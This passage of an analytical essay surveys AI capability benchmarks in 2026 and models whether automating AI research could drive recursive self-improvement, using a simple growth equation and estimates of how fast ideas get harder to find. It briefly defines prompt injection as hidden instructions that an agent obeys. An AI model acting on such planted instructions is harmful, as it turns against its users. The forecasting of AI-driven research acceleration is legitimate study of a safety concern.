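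So effort has fallen for long jobs more than for short ones, but the size of the saving depends heavily on checking. Take an invented job that a person can do in 40 hours. The person spends an hour describing it to an agent, which succeeds half the time, and does the job by hand if the agent fails. If checking the result takes eight hours, the expected human effort is 1 + 8 + 0.5 × 40 = 29 hours. Now suppose the job comes with automatic tests. Checking costs nothing, so the agent can try up to five times. If the attempts are independent, all five fail only once in 32 cases, and the expected effort is 1 + 40/32, or about two and a quarter hours. (Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that gets stuck once is likely to get stuck again.)

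Automatic checking therefore lets developers train a model on a kind of task and lets users accept the results without reading them.

### Tasks that take a week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon may need minutes for a task that takes a skilled person five hours, and it will fail half the time.

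In early 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. If that continued, models would reach tasks of a full working year in about 20 months.

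The individual horizon estimates are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of its tasks were long enough. The new set has longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for most of them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single estimate.

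Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 systems, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked, but it has little bearing on progress since early 2025, which has been above thirty minutes, where difficulty rises steadily.

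The bigger question is what kinds of task the trend covers. METR added some tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design AI evaluations for its researchers, and the staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them.

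Results from inside companies are lower still. Faisal reports that Ramez Naam, an author and investor, calculated time horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their employees' real tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly five and eleven hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference may be that METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a colleague's request usually assumes knowledge of recent events.

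In his April 2025 conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan said reasoning models might be making AI's abilities more uneven, because they were good only where answers were clearly right or wrong. Cotra replied that the unevenness could end quite suddenly, since the companies really wanted a flexible system that could do things nobody had trained it to do. So far METR's results fit Narayanan's description better, although models are also improving at judgment.

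### Learning a game without instructions

A critic of the METR chart could object that developers train their models on software. The organization ARC Prize tries to avoid this problem by testing systems on puzzles they haven't seen. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, so it designs its tests to measure learning rather than stored knowledge.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of colored-grid puzzles. The system is given a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2*. That December, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

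ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game, but leading models scored under 1% at launch. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles and less than 8% on the games, so skill at reasoning about puzzles laid out in full hadn't given it much skill at exploring. This is some reason to treat reasoning and acting as separate rungs.

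In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. The model can use more or less reasoning before each move, but the setup made a larger difference:

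| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

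TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a remarkable change in two months.

In the adapted setup, some of the effort has merely moved into the scaffold. But OpenAI designed these features for managing long conversations in general, and they contain no rules for the games, so someone with a new game doesn't have to write another scaffold. On the ladder, this resembles pretraining, where a developer does a lot of work once and many users share the benefit. A scaffold that engineers built for a single job would be different, because they would have to repeat the work for each new job.

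Astra can also build some of the scaffold itself, which is work a programmer used to do. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it made its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize counted moves as well as wins, to see how much experience a player needs. About 500 members of the public had played the games. On the adapted setup, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves even after AI could win. The result matters for the ladder because data efficiency is one of the most popular candidates for the missing step.

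It also bears on a doubt that Narayanan mentioned to Cotra. He liked to play rock-paper-scissors with new models, letting them go first so he always won. When he asked one why he was so good, it suggested that he could read robot minds. It had failed to account for players taking turns in a chat. On Cotra's view, better reasoning might make up for such confusion. Narayanan doubted it would, though he said experiments could change his mind. Astra's ability to work out the rules of unfamiliar games is limited evidence for Cotra's view. The games are closed worlds where the same move always has the same effect. Astra's parameters also don't change as it plays, so anything it learns has to be kept in its notes or history. ARC Prize called the result a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

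### Proofs and proteins

Mathematics is an ideal subject for reasoning models because its answers can be checked. The top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

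The best systems have different strengths. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results. Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167.

Proteins are a better test of generality, since biologists normally design them with specialized models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Designers usually want a protein that binds, or attaches, to a particular target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets OpenAI tried. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News's *OpenAI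 says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

A system whose designs work only 11% of the time can still be useful, again because its output is easy to check. That rate would be far too low for booking flights, but a laboratory can test many designs and keep the ones that bind. If the designs succeed or fail independently, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that works.

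Specialized models did help supply sequences and choose candidates. This limits how much of the result can be credited to the general model, but it matters less on a scale that measures human effort. If GPT-6.2 can find and use the right specialized tool, the biologist doesn't have to. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined something similar, a future system that downloads a chess program because it plays chess badly itself. The result would be stronger evidence if the model could have set up the tools for each target alone than if OpenAI's scientists had to do it.

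### Guesses and office work

A person who relies on a model for facts needs to be able to tell when its answers are unreliable. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed instead of declining on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. That is a share of the questions it missed, not of all its answers. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. The user then has to find the 24 wrong answers among 84 that look much alike.

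The same model can solve research problems in mathematics, so a model that scores well on hard questions may still show poor judgment on easy ones. But developers seem able to train models to guess much less, though this may make them worse in other ways. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026).

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard may be demanding, since Epoch's staff are researchers, but meeting an employer's standard on real tasks is close to what most people would mean by doing someone's job.

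### Open-world evaluations

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued for some time that benchmarks miss much of what matters about agents. Their alternative is the *open-world evaluation*, in which researchers give an agent one long task in the real world, usually only once, and describe in detail what it did. They used this method for the iPhone app that an agent submitted to Apple. A single success doesn't give a success rate, but a task that costs $1,000 and involves Apple's reviewers is hard to repeat often enough to measure one.

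Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, applied their standards to the operating system that Google's agents built for $916.92 in May 2026. Besides the enormous prompt and the unreported attempts, they worried that the agents might have copied existing code. Students often write small operating systems as coursework, so many examples are online. Google acknowledged the risk but didn't report comparing the agents' code with existing code. It also didn't publish the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't make the comparison. Even without direct copying, patterns from the training data could have made this a relatively easy project, so the result might be weak evidence of whether agents can write new kinds of software.

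This is a fair criticism of Google's evidence, but the copying objection is weaker as an argument about the ladder. Most programmers are paid to write software that resembles existing software, and an agent that can adapt a familiar design to a new request still reduces the effort that request takes. Their question about the scaffold matters more, because nobody outside Google knows whether the scaffold would work as well on a different large project. If Google tuned it to operating systems, the effort has mostly moved from one group of engineers to another.

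In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that current agents can have two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working where mistakes are serious, and working without a person. A Waymo car does dangerous work alone, but it can only drive. A doctor can ask a general chatbot about a diagnosis, provided the doctor makes the decision. A general agent can organize someone's notes alone overnight because a mistake would do little harm.

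Narayanan also thinks people overestimate how much work coding agents save. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that writing and debugging was about a third of the work, and says agents are reducing only that part. If so, an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would reduce the total effort by about a third. That would be a small step compared with pretraining, which cut the data needed for some tasks from a million labelled examples to a few hundred. But his estimate is for professional software with customers. For someone who can't code and wants a small program for personal use, writing the code was nearly the whole obstacle, and agents have cut the effort from months of study to an evening.

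Narayanan's position on AGI has become harder to fit on one ladder. He told the audience in Seoul that in one sense he agrees with people who say AGI is already here. He meant that existing models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades even if they stopped improving, as people gradually dealt with reliability, regulation and knowledge that only professionals have. He still sees "a very long way to go" before AI thinks like a human. His main example is creativity. People who are stuck on a problem can sleep on it and find a better way to represent it, which he says today's systems can't do. He called these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

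So whether we are "not very high up" the ladder now depends on which of these two goals is at the top. Narayanan still holds that view about humanlike thought. But if the goal is economically valuable work, which is how most AI companies define AGI, the view is hard to reconcile with his own remark that economic potential "is not gated by capability".

### A personal assistant by the end of 2026

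Narayanan had said in advance what would change his mind. In Asterisk, Cotra asked him to imagine that 2025 or 2026 brought a "fairly general-purpose personal assistant" that needed no special setup, handled email and flight bookings, and was good enough for people to choose to use it. Cotra asked whether that would change his view of how quickly AI would affect the real world.

"That would definitely be a big shift," he answered. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected such agents within a week. Developers then ran into about half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost, missing context and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent obeys them. If developers overcame all of these in one or two years, "even for one application", he said it would "significantly change my evaluation" and he would want to understand how it had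 happened so fast.

With less than a month of 2026 left, developers have met part of this test. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an agent mode that could work through websites and read a connected email account, asking for the user's approval before steps such as a purchase. The abilities Cotra listed now exist in a product. Whether the product works well enough for people to want it is partly a matter of taste, but Narayanan's rule about the three properties implies that in July 2026 he thought it didn't. An assistant that spends money and writes to people in its owner's name is general-purpose and can make serious mistakes, so by his rule it still needs supervision.

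The phrase "even for one application" sets a lower standard, and coding comes closest to meeting it. Programmers have adopted coding agents quickly, and the agents can work for hours without getting stuck. Narayanan would probably answer that engineers still have to review the code before anyone depends on it. That is true, but it is a much smaller concern than the one he raised in April 2025, when he doubted that more computing power alone could solve the reliability problem. His general view of AI's effects has hardly changed.

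A product can also fail Cotra's test because it is too expensive or too slow, which has little to do with the ladder. So she proposed another version, in which a small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it checks everything three times and costs too much to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect high costs to last. The App Store agent is a modest example, since it was expensive but got the app published. However, it also invented a phone number, the kind of error that would be a problem when planning a wedding.

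## Does AI that does AI research speed up the climb?

People found every rung on the ladder so far, so the time between rungs has depended on how fast people can think, write code and run experiments. AI companies now hand some of this work to AI agents. If AI systems did most of it, the next few rungs might come in quick succession, and the time between earlier rungs would be a poor guide to how soon later ones will arrive.

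The statistician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this in the 1960s. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and AI companies now call the process *recursive self-improvement*. They use the term loosely, both for AI that helps people build the next AI, which already exists, and for a hypothetical loop that needs no people. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years.

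### Seventy years of automating software

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this worry in chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*, right after they describe the ladder. They point out that programmers have been automating software production for decades. High-level languages and compilers were early steps, and cloud services later let small teams rent servers instead of buying and installing them. AI that writes code continues this trend, so they expect progress to speed up gradually, with no single moment of take-off.

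IBM's 1957 Fortran compiler cut the number of statements a programmer had to write by a factor of about 20, but runaway progress did not follow. Programmers wrote larger programs, and they still had to decide what the programs should do.

Simple arithmetic shows why the next stage of the trend could feel different. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of research work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. If *f* rose steadily from zero by ten percentage points a year, the speed would double in the first five years and then grow fivefold in the next four. Compilers and cloud services never brought *f* close to 1, so their history mostly covers the range where speed rises slowly.

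Real automation is unlikely to rise so steadily, because the last few percent of the work is probably the hardest. OpenAI similarly says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

### Crowded fields and costly hardware

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add limits unrelated to typing speed. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they doubt that central ideas are changing any faster, partly because of the herding they blame for the neglect of neural networks. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas struggle in crowded fields. They call this an "ossification of canon" and attribute it to researchers falling back on well-known papers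 when they can't keep up with all the new ones.

It is unclear whether this would hold back AI agents that do research. An agent can read far more papers than a person, so it has less need to rely on famous ones. But it learned from the existing literature, where famous ideas appear most often, and a thousand copies of one model may all produce the same hunches. Agents could also make the problem worse for people by adding to the results they have to sift through.

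Two of the essay's other limits are more practical. Researchers need expensive hardware to develop new approaches, including reasoning models. Companies have also become more secretive, which makes it harder for one laboratory to build on another's discoveries. A laboratory's agents can't do much about this, since they know no more about its rivals' unpublished work than its staff do.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out recursive self-improvement, and they allow that it could speed up methods without limit. But they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment", and they note that AI development already relies heavily on AI.

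The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment. Its model has curves that grow extremely fast but no discontinuities. The project compares these curves to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimeter apart are at nearly the same height, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it." It also accepts that AI research might one day become resistant to new ideas, but sees no sign of this yet. It argues that the usual delays in adopting a technology hardly apply inside an AI company, whose staff are skilled users and can try each new model immediately.

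So both sides expect continuous progress but disagree about how fast it will become, which depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### A simple model

Economists who study research have a standard way to write this down. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed set of chips. If *S* doubles, the company can do the same work with half the computing. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then

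growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R* × *S*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant and β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time the software becomes twice as good, researchers need twice as much effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. If β is 0, past progress makes no difference to the difficulty.

As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more researchers, because a company whose software is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *R* is then proportional to *S*, and the equation becomes

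growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(1−β)

Everything now depends on whether β is below or above 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a year:

| | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of *S* | +23% | none | −24% |
| Time for the second doubling | 10 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 2 months | 12 months | 12 years |
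| Time for the first ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 47 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With β at 0.7, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years and four months. This is impossible because training a capable model always takes some computing, so the growth must slow at some point, but the formula doesn't show where.

None of the three curves has a jump, so both sides could say afterwards that progress had been continuous. The curves would also be hard to tell apart early on, because benchmarks are much too crude to distinguish a second doubling that takes ten months from one that takes sixteen.

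### Estimates of β

Economists estimate β by comparing how fast research effort has grown with how fast the results have improved. If effort doubled twice while software efficiency doubled three times, each doubling of effort produced 1.5 doublings of efficiency. Writers on AI usually call this ratio *r*, which equals 1/β in this model. Progress under full automation accelerates if *r* is above 1.

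In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated β for several industries. It was about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. The chip figure is low even though doubling a chip's density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because density had grown more than a millionfold in that time. These estimates vary too much for anyone to take β for AI from another industry.

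The estimates of *r* for AI itself are too imprecise to show whether it is above 1, where progress would compound. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. The inputs and outputs of AI research are also hard to measure. Companies don't publish full records of who worked on what, and a better result may come from a new idea, more data or more chips.

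Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more confident that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Forethought's later simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, distinguishes the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research from the later acceleration or slowdown of progress, two effects that people often confuse. It considers values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, which correspond to a β between 2.5 and about 0.3. It estimates a roughly 60% chance that full automation would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

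Even if β is 1.4, the initial speed-up should produce a burst of fast progress before the slowdown. If research suddenly went eight times as fast, for example, *S* would have to double more than seven times before the growth rate fell back to its level before the speed-up. A laboratory could climb a rung or two during that burst.

### Will chips run short?

A thousand AI researchers still have to share the company's chips to test their ideas. This is probably the most serious objection to the model, which treats research effort as if it were only thinking.

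The objection is easy to add to the equation. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers, with the same number of chips for experiments, raises useful research effort by only 52% (an invented figure). Then *R* is proportional to *S*^0.6, and the growth rate of *S* varies as *S*^(0.6−β). With β at 0.7, each doubling of *S* reduces the growth rate by about 7% instead of raising it by 23%, so a moderate shortage of chips is enough to make growth slow down rather than explode.

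Those who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but better algorithms help much less if researchers have to test each idea on a model about as large as the latest ones, since those models grow too.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic economic model, the companies could substitute one for the other fairly easily, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. But when they accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, extra researchers achieved little without extra chips. Their data cover only four companies and can't show which economic model is right.

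OpenAI's own records suggest that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted where its staff could run its Astra model, for security reasons. Computing for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but staff used the equivalent of about 85% of the freed capacity on other models, according to the company's September report. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher in a later survey would have given up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. If those hypothetical answers are a fair guide, the researchers value a given share of their computing more than the same share of their staff.

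The model holds the number of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software. In reality, companies keep buying more chips, so a shortage may slow the process without stopping it.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

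Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubling of speed during this period can't be used to estimate β, because speed rises while AI takes over a growing share of the work, whether ideas are getting harder to find slowly or quickly. According to Anthropic's own index, which relies partly on ratings by its model Claude, the model led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work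 in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Automation rose more steeply over these months than the gradual increase Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on the short time horizons of agents in daily work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied that agents would manage tasks 111 times as long as those they actually complete at OpenAI. The gap also widened between June and October. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, because a laboratory can speed up a lot even if its agents can't handle long projects by themselves. Its researchers can break a project into short tasks, give those to agents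 and correct the results.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on such tasks. In November, for the second *Research acceleration* report (2026), it estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work made an even larger difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

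Part of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of open-ended ones. If routine tasks grow from a fifth of the total to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 22% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in ability. But its September report also described researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

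Each researcher's agents also ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day on average, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time is a poor measure of progress, though, and researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' weak research judgment.

### Refining a rung or finding one

In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A plan is much shorter than the program that carries it out, so planning would be a small part of the text even if agents did all of it. It is more telling that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

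Completing a task that takes a few hours, chosen by somebody who knows what a good result would look like, is very different from discovering a new rung. In 2017 an agent could have saved the transformer's inventors weeks by running their translation tests, but nobody could have learned from a good score that the design would lead to chatbots. Success rates on delegated tasks measure the part of research that comes after somebody has had the idea and before anybody understands its importance.

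Still, faster testing can help people find a rung. Suppose one promising idea in a thousand leads to one. A laboratory that tests 50 ideas a year would take 20 years on average to find it. If agents let the laboratory test 500 a year, it would take two. This works only if researchers can identify the right idea with small, cheap experiments, as they could with AlexNet but not with GPT-3's learning from prompts.

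Refinement alone might be enough to reach the next rung if that rung, like prompting, mainly needs a larger model. Seven doublings of *S* would let a company do with its present chips what would otherwise take 128 times as many. In the simple model, those doublings take about four years if β is 0.7 and about 19 if it is 1.4. But if the next rung requires a new idea, as the transformer did, no value of *S* guarantees reaching it.

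METR measured improvement on well-defined tasks, and nobody knows whether the search for new rungs has sped up by as much. If it has, the pace at which rungs arrive in the earlier toy calculation would double. The chance of another rung within five years would then rise from 17% to 32% on the slowest count, and from 63% to 86% when the count starts with AlexNet.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Better pretraining improves a rung that already exists, but agents at OpenAI have at least begun to suggest experiments as well as run them.
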